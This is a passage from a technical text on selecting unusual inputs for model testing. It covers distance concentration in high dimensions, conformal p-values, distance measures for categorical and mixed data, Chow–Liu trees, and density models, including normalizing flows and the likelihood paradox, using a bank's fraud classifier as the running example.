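Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues (1999), in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, proved a general version of the result for the distances between a query point and a fixed number of data points. Divide the distance, or some fixed power of it, by its own average. If the variance of this ratio shrinks to zero as the number of dimensions grows, then for any ε above zero

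P[farthest distance ≤ (1 + ε) × nearest distance] → 1

The result follows because, under the condition, each distance divided by the average converges to 1, so the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest also converges to 1. Independent, identically distributed features satisfy the condition, as does an example in the paper in which every feature is correlated with every other. The condition fails if all the features are copies of one feature, because the points then lie on a line however many features there are. In simulations, the effect appeared with as few as 10 to 15 dimensions.

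*On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space*, by Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim, examines how fast this convergence happens. It defines relative contrast as the gap between the farthest and nearest distances, divided by the nearest, and shows that it falls as 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The gap depends on the exponent *k* in the distance formula (Σ|xⱼ − yⱼ|ᵏ)^(1/k). It stays bounded for Euclidean distance, where *k* is 2, but grows with √d for Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences, where *k* is 1. In 1,000 trials with ten random points in 20 dimensions, Manhattan distance had higher relative contrast than Euclidean distance 97.1% of the time. The paper recommends Manhattan distance, or exponents below 1, for data with many dimensions. However, higher contrast does not by itself make a ranking more accurate, since raising every distance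 to the tenth power would greatly increase the contrast without changing the ranking.

Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, proved that the standard outlier scores based on neighbour distances or local density also concentrate, although more slowly when the data have heavy tails.

### When distances stay informative

A small relative difference in distance can be enough to identify unusual inputs for testing. In the 768-feature example, an input at distance 31 is only 12% farther from the mean than a typical one, but hardly any ordinary input is that far away. Whether unusual inputs stand out depends on how their differences compare with the combined random variation of all the features.

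Suppose the cut-off selects 5% of ordinary inputs, and an unusual input is shifted by four standard deviations in one feature. The rule catches such an input 98% of the time if that is the only feature, 29% if there are 99 other features that carry no information about the change, and 10% if there are 999. If instead the input is shifted by half a standard deviation in every feature, the rule catches it 8% of the time with one feature, about half the time with 100, and 99.9% of the time with 1,000. Adding features therefore improves detection if they carry information about the change and weakens it otherwise. This matters for later experiments on embeddings, because many directions of an embedding may be irrelevant to the model's errors.

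*The Curse Revisited* (Vandaele, Kang and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for neighbours. It models each observed point as a true point plus independent random noise in each of its d features, and compares the distances from one point to two others. If the gap between the two true squared distances grows faster than √d, the probability that the truly nearer point also looks nearer tends to 1, even when noise makes up most of the observed distances. If the gap grows more slowly, that probability tends to 1/2. The strength of the noise affects how quickly the probability approaches its limit, but not which limit it approaches.

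In one of their examples, the nearer point coincides with the query, and the other point differs from the query by *k*^(−1/α) in the *k*-th feature. If the differences shrink faster than they do at α = 4, where the 10,000th feature still contributes a difference of 0.1, noise eventually hides which point is nearer. The assumption of independent noise is strong, but it leads to a more useful question than concentration does, namely whether each added feature brings enough signal to outweigh its noise.

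Real features also depend on one another, which slows concentration. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (He, Kumar and Chang, 2012) measured the average distance from a query to the data, divided by the distance to its nearest neighbour, in four collections of image features. It defined effective dimension as the number of directions needed to keep 85% of the variance.

| Image features | Dimensions | Effective dimension | Average distance ÷ nearest distance (Euclidean) |
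|---|---|---|---|
| SIFT (local patches) | 128 | 40 | 4.23 |
| GIST (overall layout) | 384 | 71 | 1.78 |
| Colour histograms | 1,382 | 22 | 4.81 |
| Bag of visual words | 10,000 | 71 | 1.66 |

The colour histograms have more than three times as many dimensions as the GIST features but much better contrast, so the raw number of dimensions is evidently a poor guide to contrast. In *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel*, Ting, Washio and colleagues (2021) say low intrinsic dimension may explain why nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate on high-dimensional data. If distances concentrated fully, the classifiers' predictions would be random.

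### Cut-offs from held-out data

Setting the cut-off at a percentile of held-out distances avoids assuming normality, provided that the held-out inputs were not used to train the embedding or estimate the mean and covariance. Their distances then behave like those of fresh inputs, so the cut-off allows for the number of features, heavy tails and errors in the covariance matrix. In the example with 768 features and 1,000 training points, the held-out inputs would also have an average squared distance of around 3,339.

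The true false-alarm rate still depends on which inputs happen to be in the held-out set, or calibration set. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact distribution of this rate. With *n* calibration inputs and an intended rate of α, it is Beta(ℓ, *n* + 1 − ℓ), where ℓ is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. For an intended rate of 1% and 1,000 calibration payments, the true rate has a 95% chance of being between about 0.5% and 1.7%. On a million payments a day, that means about 5,000 to 17,000 false alarms. With 100,000 calibration payments, the range narrows to between 9,400 and 10,600.

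As with rare frauds, a correct false-alarm rate may still leave testers with very few novel inputs. Suppose that 100 of the million payments are novel, and that a rule catches 90% of them with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It selects 90 novel payments and 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. Only 90 of the 10,089 selected payments, or 0.9%, are novel. Novel payments are 89 times as common among the selections as in the full stream, but a tester who labeled 200 selections at random would find fewer than two novel payments on average. For half of the selected payments to be novel, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000.

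The testers could instead label the 200 most distant payments each day. They would get 200 payments even on days when nothing novel arrives, so they could not tell from the ranking alone whether any of those payments is unusual for ordinary traffic.

### Conformal p-values and false discoveries

Conformal p-values put that comparison on a common scale. Given *n* calibration inputs and any score that is higher for stranger inputs, the p-value of a new input is

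p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

For example, if four of 999 calibration payments score at least as high as a new payment, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the new payment is ordinary, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the 1,000 scores, so the chance of a p-value this small is 0.5%. This holds as long as the calibration inputs and the new input are interchangeable, whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score.

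Testers can then limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of ordinary inputs among those they select, usually with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They sort the p-values of all *m* new inputs from smallest to largest, find the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most α*k*/*m*, and select the inputs with the *k* smallest p-values. If α is 10%, at most 10% of the selected inputs should be ordinary on average. The p-values are not independent, because they share one calibration set, but Bates and colleagues proved that the guarantee still holds if the ordinary inputs are independent of one another and of the calibration data. Repeated payments by the same customer may violate that condition.

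One test of the method used card payments, with 2,000 payments for calibration and an isolation forest, which scores an input by how few random splits separate it from the rest. With a target false discovery rate of 20%, a variant of the procedure that estimates the share of ordinary inputs had an average rate of 19.1% and found 68% of the frauds. However, frauds made up 10% of each test set, against 0.17% of the original data, so the task was much easier than finding fraud in the original data.

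Rarity matters so much because a conformal p-value cannot be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1). With 999 calibration payments, the strangest payment ever made would still have a p-value of 0.001. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, derive what this floor implies. For *m*₁ novel inputs to pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure by themselves, even if every one of them scores above the whole calibration set, the testers need

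n + 1 ≥ m / (α m₁)

If 100 of a million payments are novel and α is 10%, the testers need about 100,000 calibration payments. On average, about 10 ordinary payments would also score above the whole calibration set, so about 9% of the roughly 110 selected payments would be ordinary. With only 1,000 calibration payments, the procedure must select either at least 9,991 payments or none. Only about 1,100 would normally reach the minimum p-value, and accepting larger p-values requires proportionally more payments, so the procedure would almost always select nothing.

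Detection can fall abruptly as novel inputs become rarer. Hennhöfer and Preisach calculated that with 1,000 calibration inputs, 1,000 test inputs and α at 10%, a perfect score finds all the novel inputs if there are ten, but an average of only 3.1% of them if there are five. *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026) likewise notes that the size of the calibration set becomes a much tighter constraint when novel inputs are rare.

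The guarantee also holds only on average. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) stresses that the share of false discoveries in any one selection can be higher. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that protect a user against an unlucky calibration set with, for example, 90% probability. With one of their adjustments, the smallest possible p-value rises to about 4.6/*n*, so the user needs several times as much calibration data. In tests on eight datasets with 2,000 calibration inputs each, Hennhöfer and Preisach found that this protection reduced the median share of anomalies detected from 10.3% to 0.7%.

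### What calibration cannot repair

Calibration does not improve the score, so a novel payment that looks like an ordinary one gets an ordinary p-value, however large the calibration set. In the same tests, each batch had five anomalies among 100 inputs. With 2,000 calibration inputs, 17 of the 24 combinations of dataset and scoring method found fewer than 15% of the anomalies. Doubling the calibration set from 1,000 to 2,000 inputs changed the result by at most 3.3 percentage points.

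A high AUROC did not prevent this. The share of anomalies found had a rank correlation of only 0.43 with AUROC, but 0.92 with the share of anomalies that scored above the 99.5th percentile of ordinary inputs. One method had an AUROC of 0.970 on a dataset of handwritten digits and found 4% of the anomalies, while another had an AUROC of 0.867 on satellite data and found 34%. Judging a score by the extreme end of its ranking requires labelled examples of novel inputs, and future novel inputs may not resemble those examples.

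The guarantees also fail when ordinary traffic changes after calibration, and even a small change has a larger effect when there are many features. Suppose a cut-off selects 5% of ordinary payments, and in December the spread of every feature grows by 10%. The cut-off then selects 7.5% of payments if there is one feature, but about 40% if there are 100 independent normal features. Selecting 40% may usefully alert testers to the change, but it no longer narrows their search.

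If testers know how much more common each kind of input has become, they can weight the calibration inputs to match. Without weighting, Hennhöfer and Preisach measured a median false discovery rate of about 25% under a strong shift, where the target was 10%. However, the weights are difficult to estimate, and uneven weights reduce the amount of usable calibration data. Weighting also cannot help with kinds of payment missing from the calibration set, such as the first payments from a country the bank has just entered.

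A correct overall rate can hide large differences between groups. If one country accounts for 1% of ordinary payments, a rule that selects every payment from that country and no others has a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%. The rule is calibrated, but the test set would cover only that country.

A p-value also contains no information about the model's answer. The fraud classifier may be right about a €50,000 purchase with the smallest possible p-value and wrong about the €45 grocery fraud, whose p-value might be 0.6.

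## What mathematics shows about categorical and mixed data

Half of the bank's fields are categorical. The values of merchant type, country and card type, called levels, have no natural order. If the software stores France as 1, Germany as 2 and Brazil as 3, the average of a French payment and a Brazilian one is "Germany", and renumbering the countries can change the distances between payments. In *A General Coefficient of Similarity and Some of Its Properties*, Gower (1971) accepted numeric codes only as a convenience in computing.

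The usual remedy is one-hot coding, which replaces the field with one column per level. A payment has a 1 in the column for its level and a 0 in the others. Each column has a mean and a standard deviation, so testers can apply a distance rule to it, but both numbers depend only on how common the level is.

### The z-score of a level

Let *f* be the share of training payments that have a given level. The column for that level has a mean of *f* and a variance of *f*(1 − *f*), so a payment with the level has a z-score of

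z = (1 − f) / √[f(1 − f)] = √[(1 − f) / f]

This is above *k* when *f* is below 1/(1 + *k*²). A cut-off of two standard deviations flags every level found in fewer than 20% of payments, and a cut-off of three flags every level found in fewer than 10%. On a normally distributed field, the same cut-offs flag 4.6% and 0.27% of payments.

Z-score cut-offs can give absurd results on categorical fields. If a field has ten equally common levels, each level has a z-score of exactly 3, so a cut-off of 2 flags every payment and a cut-off of 3 flags none. With eleven equally common levels, the z-score rises to about 3.2, and a cut-off of 3 flags every payment.

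A level that never occurred in training has no z-score, because the formula would divide by zero. Software often hides this problem by encoding the new level as 0 in every column of the field. A 0 has a z-score of −√[f/(1 − f)], where f is the share of training inputs with that column's level. If the training payments came equally from four countries, a payment from a fifth would get −0.58 in all four columns. A payment from a known country gets 1.73 in its own column, so the payment from the new country would look like the most ordinary one.

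### Mahalanobis distance on one categorical field

The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the covariances between columns, gives the same answer as the z-score. Van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased mixed variables distance*, write the covariance matrix of the 0/1 columns as

S = diag(p) − p pᵀ

where p lists the shares of the levels. The columns always add up to 1, so S has no inverse until the testers drop one of them. Which one they drop does not affect the distances of known levels.

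Testers can find the distance without inverting S, because it equals the largest z-score on any weighted sum of the columns. For a single categorical field, a weighted sum simply assigns a number to each level. To make one level as extreme as possible, the other levels should all get the same number, since spreading them around their average would increase the standard deviation without moving the mean. That leaves the 0/1 column of the level itself, so

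D² = (1 − f) / f = 1/f − 1

On one categorical field, then, Mahalanobis distance measures only rarity. A country with 1% of payments is at a distance of 9.9 and one with 0.1% is at 31.6, whether they border the bank's home country or are on another continent.

For a categorical field, the average of D² over the training payments is the number of levels minus 1. If the fields are uncorrelated, their squared distances add up, so a merchant field with 300 levels contributes 299 on average and the amount contributes 1. In practice, selecting the payments with the largest total distance mostly picks rare merchant types.

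The leverage rule from chemistry partly corrects for this. With one categorical field, a payment's leverage is one divided by the number of training payments at its level. The warning value flags levels whose share of training payments is less than a third of the average, which means below 3.3% with ten levels and below 0.11% with 300.

Dropping a column can also make an unseen level indistinguishable from the dropped one. Suppose the testers drop the column for the home country, so that a domestic payment has a 0 in every remaining country column. If the software also codes an unknown country as all zeros, a payment from a country the bank has never dealt with gets the same code as a domestic one.

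### Distances that count mismatches

The Hamming distance is the number of fields on which two records differ, so it doesn't use means. With the bank's three categorical fields, it can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3. Among a million payments, so many will tie that the testers cannot pick out the 200 most distant.

Gower's coefficient extends the idea to mixed data. Gower defined it as a similarity, and subtracting it from 1 gives a distance:

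d(x, y) = Σ wⱼ dⱼ(x, y) / Σ wⱼ

For a categorical field, dⱼ is 0 if the two records match and 1 if they do not. For a numeric field, it is |xⱼ − yⱼ| / Rⱼ, where Rⱼ is the range of the field. The weights wⱼ are usually all 1. Both sums omit any field with a missing value.

Equal weights do not give the fields equal influence, as *Gower's Similarity Coefficients with Automatic Weight Selection* (D'Orazio, 2024) shows with age and smoking. If ages in the data span 85 years, a 15-year-old and a 78-year-old who both smoke are 0.37 apart, while two 24-year-olds, only one of whom smokes, are 0.5 apart. This is because any mismatch on a categorical field counts as a difference of 1, but a numeric field reaches 1 only when the two records are at opposite ends of its range.

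Van de Velden and colleagues measured the imbalance in simulated data. A range-scaled numeric field contributed an average of 0.19 to the distance between two random records if it was normally distributed, and 0.09 if it was strongly skewed, as payment amounts tend to be. A categorical field contributes an average of 0.5 if it has two equally common levels and 0.8 if it has five. They correct this by dividing each field's distance by its average, so that every field contributes equally. D'Orazio instead searches for weights that make each field's distance correlate about equally with the total distance.

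Treating one-hot columns as ordinary numbers creates a similar bias. In data on 408 football players, with seven numeric and seven categorical fields, van de Velden and colleagues found that standardised one-hot columns made the categorical fields contribute far more than the numeric ones. An established correction went too far and made the numeric fields dominate. D'Orazio calls treating such columns as quantities a common mistake without foundation. The practice continues, sometimes with good results. An outlier detector in *From Zero to Hero* (2026) took one-hot columns as numeric features and beat an isolation forest on five of seven datasets. However, that detector learns its scores from data, so its success does not show that a fixed distance formula would work on such columns.

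### Weighting mismatches by frequency

A mismatch between two common merchant types may mean less than one that involves a rare type. Under the occurrence frequency (OF) measure, the distance between two different levels with shares *f* and *g* is

ln(1/f) × ln(1/g)

If supermarkets take 30% of payments, restaurants 20% and bookshops 0.5%, a supermarket is 1.9 from a restaurant and 6.4 from a bookshop. The inverse measure, IOF, multiplies the logarithms of the levels' counts instead. With a million training payments, the supermarket is then 154 from the restaurant and 107 from the bookshop, so the bookshop is now the closer of the two.

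Chandola, Boriah and Kumar (2007), in *Similarity Measures for Categorical Data*, compared 14 similarity measures on 23 datasets, after converting any numeric fields to categories. They published the comparison in 2008 as *Similarity measures for categorical data*. In each dataset, they treated one class as outliers and the rest as normal, then scored each test record by its distance to the tenth-nearest normal training record. Each test set had equal numbers of outliers and normal records. They reported the share of true outliers in the top-scoring half, so guessing would give 0.5.

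| Measure | Treatment of levels | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Lin | Weights both matches and mismatches by frequency | 0.67 |
| OF | Makes mismatches on rare levels larger | 0.66 |
| Overlap | Counts matches, like Hamming distance | 0.59 |
| IOF | Makes mismatches on common levels larger | 0.49 |
| Eskin | Makes mismatches smaller in fields with many levels | 0.38 |
| Smirnov | Weights by the frequencies of all levels in the field | 0.28 |

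Results differed greatly between datasets, which the averages don't show. On one dataset OF found all the outliers and IOF found none, while on another IOF found them all and OF found 28%. Chandola and colleagues concluded that no measure was always better or worse than the others. The researchers also chose whole classes to serve as outliers, rather than inputs that a model got wrong, so even the best average is little help in choosing which payments to label.

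### Binary fingerprints

Most of the fragments that a chemical fingerprint records are absent from most molecules, so a count of matching bits makes nearly all molecules look alike. The Jaccard–Tanimoto similarity leaves out the shared absences:

J = a / (a + b + c)

Here *a* is the number of fragments in both molecules, and *b* and *c* are the numbers found in only one of them. This coefficient is the special case of Gower's coefficient in which every field records presence or absence and fragments absent from both molecules are ignored.

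Suppose two molecules have 30 and 34 fragments from a list of 166, and share 22. Their Jaccard–Tanimoto similarity is 22/42, or 0.524, although 88% of their bits match. *GenoITS* (Vallés-Pardo, Serrano-Candelas and colleagues, 2024) uses a published cut-off of 0.528 for models that predict whether chemicals damage genetic material. A new chemical is inside the domain if its similarity to at least one training chemical is above the cut-off, so this pair falls just short. If the two molecules shared 23 fragments instead of 22, their similarity would be 0.56, which is above the cut-off.

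GenoITS also checks leverage, Euclidean distance and the range of each descriptor, and accepts a chemical that passes any one of the four checks. A tester selecting chemicals outside the domain would therefore get only those that fail all four, probably a much smaller set than any single check would produce.

Payments can also have fingerprints, such as the set of merchant types a customer used in the past year. Two customers are only slightly more alike if neither has ever bought a boat.

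### One payment under two distances

Suppose the bank's testers can label only one more payment and want to choose the more distant of two. They use four fields: amount, merchant type, country and card type. A typical training payment is a €60 debit card purchase at a domestic supermarket.

- Payment C is identical except that the amount is €460.
- Payment D is identical except that the merchant is a bookshop.

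Training amounts have a standard deviation of €40 and a range of €5,000. Under Gower's distance with equal weights, C differs in one of four fields, by 400/5,000 = 0.08, so its distance is 0.08/4 = 0.02. D has a mismatch in one of four fields, so its distance is 1/4 = 0.25. The testers label the bookshop purchase.

Now suppose they measure the amount in standard deviations and add 1 for each mismatch. C is 10 away from the typical payment and D is 1 away, so they label the €460 purchase instead.

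The two distances weight a mismatch differently. C is more distant than D whenever one mismatch counts for less than ten standard deviations of the amount. A mismatch counts for one standard deviation in the second distance and for the whole range, which is 125 standard deviations, in Gower's distance. If the training data also contained a single payment that extended the range to €50,000, C's Gower distance would fall to 0.002 and D's would stay the same.

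More elaborate weights and a more elaborate formula still give different answers about whether C or D ranks higher. With the equalising weights of van de Velden and colleagues, a mismatch in merchant type would count for about as much as one standard deviation in amount, if amounts are as skewed as in their simulation and two random payments differ in merchant type 80% of the time. C would then rank higher. With Mahalanobis distance, D ranks higher if the fields are uncorrelated, because a bookshop payment adds 199 to the squared distance, given that bookshops make up 0.5% of payments, and the extra €400 adds 100.

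Van de Velden and colleagues say their weights only stop a field's type or scale from determining its influence and are not optimal in any sense. A good weighting for testing would depend on whether the classifier makes more errors on unusual amounts or on unusual merchants, which testers need labels to find out.

### Why nearly every combination is new

None of these distances measures whether a combination of levels has occurred before. Testing for new combinations quickly becomes less useful as fields are added, because the number of possible combinations multiplies. Ten fields with ten levels each have ten billion possible combinations. A million training payments can cover at most 0.01% of them, so if payments were spread evenly, at least 99.99% of new payments would have combinations that never occurred in training.

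Real payments cluster on common levels, but new combinations can still be frequent. Suppose the fields are independent and each has one level with 70% of payments, with the other nine levels sharing the rest equally. About a third of new payments would be new combinations. At a million payments a day, that is over 300,000, so the testers need a way to judge which new combinations are surprising.

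The simplest probability model treats the fields as independent and multiplies the shares of the levels:

P(x) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_d

The independence model needs only 90 free parameters for the ten fields, and it gives every combination of known levels a probability above zero. It also ranks payments differently from Mahalanobis distance. A payment with a 0.1% level in one field and 50% levels in the other nine has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 1,008, while a payment with 10% levels in all ten fields has a squared distance of 90. Under independence, the second combination is nearly 20,000 times less probable than the first. The rankings differ because the squared distance adds up terms like 1/*f*, so one rare level can dominate the sum, while the logarithm of the probability adds up terms like ln *f*, whose magnitude grows slowly as *f* falls.

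### Common values that are rare together

A score that assumes the fields are independent can be misleading when they depend on one another. Chandola and colleagues give a table of 90 coloured shapes in which 35 are red, 28 are circles, five are green and five are triangles. Two are red circles and two are green triangles, so the two combinations are equally rare. If colour and shape were independent, the expected counts would be 10.9 red circles and 0.3 green triangles, so a score based on independence would rate the green triangles as very strange and the red circles as ordinary.

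Whether green triangles or red circles should go into a test set depends on the purpose. Green triangles have rare values, while red circles have common values that seldom occur together. Das and Schneider (2007), in *Detecting Anomalous Records in Categorical Data Sets*, note that a probability model of the whole record tends to pick out records with rare values, which are not always the anomalies people want. They instead compare the probability of a combination with the probabilities of its parts. In the table, red circles occur at 0.18 times the rate that independence predicts, and green triangles at 7.2 times that rate, so only the red circles look suspicious.

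The same thing can happen with payments. Suppose 10% of the bank's payments are made with fuel cards and 20% go to restaurants. If the two were independent, 2% of payments, or 20,000 a day, would be restaurant bills paid with a fuel card. The training data contains only ten a day, because fuel cards are meant for filling stations. These ten payments are good candidates for testing.

Rare combinations of categories hardly increase Mahalanobis distance. With one 0/1 column for fuel cards and one for restaurants, a fuel-card payment at a restaurant has z-scores of 3 and 2, and its distance would be 3.6 if the columns were uncorrelated. Their actual correlation of −0.17 raises the distance only to 3.9, even though the combination is 2,000 times rarer than it would be if the columns were independent. A correlation summarises how two columns vary over all payments, and most payments involve neither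 a fuel card nor a restaurant.

### The Chow–Liu tree

A dependence tree can represent such pairs without a table of ten billion cells. In 1968, Chow and Liu, in *Approximating Discrete Probability Distributions with Dependence Trees*, let each field depend on at most one other field, called its parent:

P(x) = P(x_root) × ∏ P(xⱼ | x_parent(j))

The product runs over every field except the root. If card type is the parent of merchant type, the model uses the share of restaurants among fuel-card payments (0.01%) instead of their share among all payments (20%). The surprise of a fuel-card payment at a restaurant, measured as −ln P, rises from 3.9 to 11.5. A tree over ten fields with ten levels each has 819 free parameters.

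To choose the parents, Chow and Liu measure how strongly each pair of fields depends on each other by its mutual information:

I(X, Y) = Σ P(x, y) ln { P(x, y) / [P(x) P(y)] }

The mutual information between two fields is zero if they are independent. The algorithm sorts all pairs from the highest mutual information to the lowest and links each pair in turn, unless the link would close a loop. Ten fields have 100 million possible trees but only 45 pairs, so the calculation is quick. Chow and Liu proved that the resulting tree minimises the information lost by replacing the true distribution with a tree.

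In their small example with four yes/no fields, the loss was 0.094 for the tree and 0.364 for a model that treated the fields as independent. They also tested the method on about 19,000 numerals handwritten by four stock clerks, with each numeral described by 96 yes/no measurements. They fitted one tree per digit to 6,947 numerals and classified the other 12,000. The trees misclassified 0.417%, compared with 0.901% for the independent model. A model in which each measurement depended on the previous one misclassified 0.829%, so most of the improvement came from choosing the right pairs.

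A tree cannot represent a dependence that appears only among three or more fields. Suppose two yes/no fields are independent and evenly split, and a third is "yes" exactly when they differ. Every pair of fields is then independent, so the tree gives all eight combinations a probability of 1/8, although four of them never occur. *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu* therefore measures the algorithm's performance on such data by how close it comes to the best possible tree, not to the true distribution. Deep density models can learn more complicated dependences but need much more data.

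Even a tree is unreliable when the counts are small, because chance alone can make two fields look dependent. For fields with *a* and *b* levels and *N* records, the estimated mutual information is too high by about (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1)/(2*N*). With 300 merchant types, 150 countries and 100,000 payments, this error is about 0.22, which is larger than any true value in Chow and Liu's small example.

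In *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026) correct for this in a Microsoft system that describes user requests by 21 categorical fields. Their correction amounts to multiplying the mutual information by *N*/(*N* + 5*ab*), which is 0.31 in the example above. They also pull the shares within a rare parent level towards the overall shares. If the parent level has fewer records than the child field has levels, they use the overall shares alone. This is a drawback for test selection because a strange purchase with a newly introduced card type will then look no stranger than the same purchase with any other card.

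### Unseen levels, rare levels and minimum counts

Testers should take payments with unseen levels out of the stream before computing any distance. *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* (2025) reserves a separate code for unknown levels and builds its list of known levels from the training data only. If the list also included production data, no level would count as unseen.

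A common alternative is to add a small number to every count, so that unseen levels get a probability above zero. The score of a payment with an unseen level then depends mainly on that number. With a million training payments, adding 1 gives an unseen level a squared Mahalanobis distance of about a million, and adding 0.1 gives it about ten million. It is more honest to count the payments with unseen levels and draw a separate sample from them.

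The chance that a new payment has an unseen level is roughly the number of levels that occurred exactly once in training, divided by the number of training payments. If 50 merchant codes occurred exactly once among a million training payments, about 50 of the next million payments should have an unseen code, and if 500 do, something has probably changed.

Grouping rare levels keeps them from taking up all the testers' labels. Suppose 200 merchant types each have 0.01% of payments. Each type has a z-score of 100, and together they account for 140,000 payments a week, 700 times as many as the testers can label. Combined into a single group with 2% of payments, they have a z-score of 7. The group may include businesses as different as casinos and piano tuners, so the testers should keep the original merchant types and spread any labels they give the group across them.

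A minimum count protects against differences that are due only to chance. If a level occurred *m* times, its estimated share has a relative error of about 1/√*m*, which is 50% for four occurrences and 10% for 100. A level that occurred twice has 2.5 times the squared distance of one that occurred five times, even though the two may well be equally common.

The significance of a missing combination depends on how often it would be expected to occur if the variables were independent. A pair of levels expected 0.3 times in the training data will be missing about three times in four by chance, so its absence is uninformative. If a pair was expected ten times and never occurred, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and a payment with that pair is worth labeling.

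## Density estimation: theory and experiments

A density estimate is a fitted model of how probable inputs are in each region of the input space. Testers can compute the estimated density of every production input and label those with the lowest values. If all the fields are categorical, a model such as the Chow–Liu tree assigns a probability to each combination of values. Numeric fields have too many possible values for this, so a model of them assigns a probability per unit instead. If the density of payment amounts near €40 is 0.01 per euro, about 1% of payments fall in any one-euro interval there.

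When the training data have a gap, an input can be close to the mean and still have low density. In the earlier example of six training payments (€4, €5, €6, €114, €115 and €116), a new payment of €60 lies exactly at the mean, but a reasonable density estimate is almost zero there. The Mahalanobis distance D does not reflect the gap because ranking inputs by D is the same as ranking them by density under a single normal distribution, which is a bad model of two clusters. The two rankings are the same because the log-density of a normal distribution is a constant minus D²/2.

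*A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes related problems with other simple boundaries. If the training points lie on a circle, the smallest convex shape around them includes the empty middle. The distance to the nearest training point detects this hole, but a single stray record can make this distance misleading.

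### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate, which averages small bumps placed on the training points, also underlies likelihood-based surprise adequacy. For one numeric field, the formula is

f(x) = (1 / nh) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

where *n* is the number of training points, K is the shape of the bump, often a normal curve, and *h* is its width, called the bandwidth. With normal bumps and a bandwidth of €5, the six payments give a density of 0.039 per euro at €115, 0.0005 at €130 and about 10⁻²⁷ at €60. Testers with one label to spend would use it on the €60 payment.

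That choice depends on the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of €60, the bumps merge into a single hill that peaks at €60, so payments in the empty middle look the least suspicious. With a bandwidth of 10 cents, the estimate is a row of spikes, and a payment of €115.50 gets a density more than 100,000 times lower than one of €115.

The usual way to choose the bandwidth is to pick the one that gives the highest average log-density on held-out inputs. Testers cannot use the fit to the training data, because narrower bumps always raise the density at the training points. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, describes the same problem for flexible density models in general. Without some restraint, maximising the likelihood of the training data leads to spikes on the training points and zero density everywhere else.

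Density is much harder to estimate when there are more features. Suppose a million training payments are spread evenly over the range of every field, and the testers count those in a box that covers 10% of each range. With one field, the box holds about 100,000 payments. With two it holds about 10,000, and with ten it holds only 0.0001 on average. A ten-field box that held 1% of the payments would have to cover 63% of every range, so its count would be a poor measure of local density. Real data are more clustered, so the problem is usually less severe, but Duarte and colleagues still warn that kernel estimates often fail in very high dimensions.

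### Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns to turn the data into a standard normal distribution by an invertible function *f*. The density of an input then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) × |det(∂f/∂x)|

The first factor is the standard normal density at the transformed point. The second, the volume term, measures how much *f* stretches the space around x. If *f* spreads out the inputs near x, they were originally close together, so the density at x is higher.

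Suppose the data has a single field, payment amount, whose logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the median payment is €40. The function f(x) = ln x − ln 40 transforms the amounts to a standard normal distribution, and its derivative is 1/x. At €40, the density is 0.399/40, or 0.010 per euro. At €100, f(x) is 0.92 and the density is 0.262/100, or 0.0026 per euro.

With many features, the determinant of an arbitrary function is slow to compute, so designers restrict the function. A common design stacks layers that each leave half of the features unchanged. In each layer, a small network uses the unchanged half to compute how far to stretch and shift the other half. The layer's determinant is then the product of the stretch factors, and the layer is easy to run backwards. Training adjusts the networks to maximize the average log-density of the training data.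 Discrete values, such as pixel brightness or amounts in cents, need a little random noise added before training, because otherwise the model can raise the density without limit by placing spikes on those values.

### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that such models could assign higher densities to images from another dataset than to the images they were trained on. They trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, then computed densities for SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They reported the results in bits per dimension (the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values), so a lower figure means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and house numbers 2.39. Over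 3,072 pixel values, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits, which corresponds to a density about 2^3,300 times higher for the house numbers.

The same thing happened with several other pairs of datasets. A flow trained on pictures of clothes (FashionMNIST) gave higher densities to handwritten digits (MNIST), with 1.83 bits for the digits and 2.96 for the clothes. One trained on celebrities' faces (CelebA) gave higher densities to house numbers. One trained on ImageNet, a large, varied collection of photographs, gave higher densities to house numbers and, by a modest margin, to CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. Two other kinds of model, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, also gave higher densities to images from the unfamiliar dataset in both pairs the group tested them on. However, a flow trained instead on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10.

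Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the volume term caused the difference, because it was much higher for house numbers. The normal density of the transformed images was slightly lower for house numbers, as one would expect. But flows with the same volume term for every image gave the same result. For those flows, the researchers could explain the difference by the means and variances of the two datasets and the curvature of the model.

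Foreign data can have a higher density than the training data simply because they vary less, even if the model has no error. Suppose the training data are standard normal in every feature, and the foreign data have the same mean but half the standard deviation. The average of −z²/2 is −0.5 for the training data and −0.125 for the foreign data, so the foreign inputs' log-density is higher by an average of 0.375 per feature, or 1,152 across 3,072 features. Their values lie unusually close to the mean, and a rule that labels the lowest-density inputs first would label them last.

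### Why a perfect density does not settle the matter

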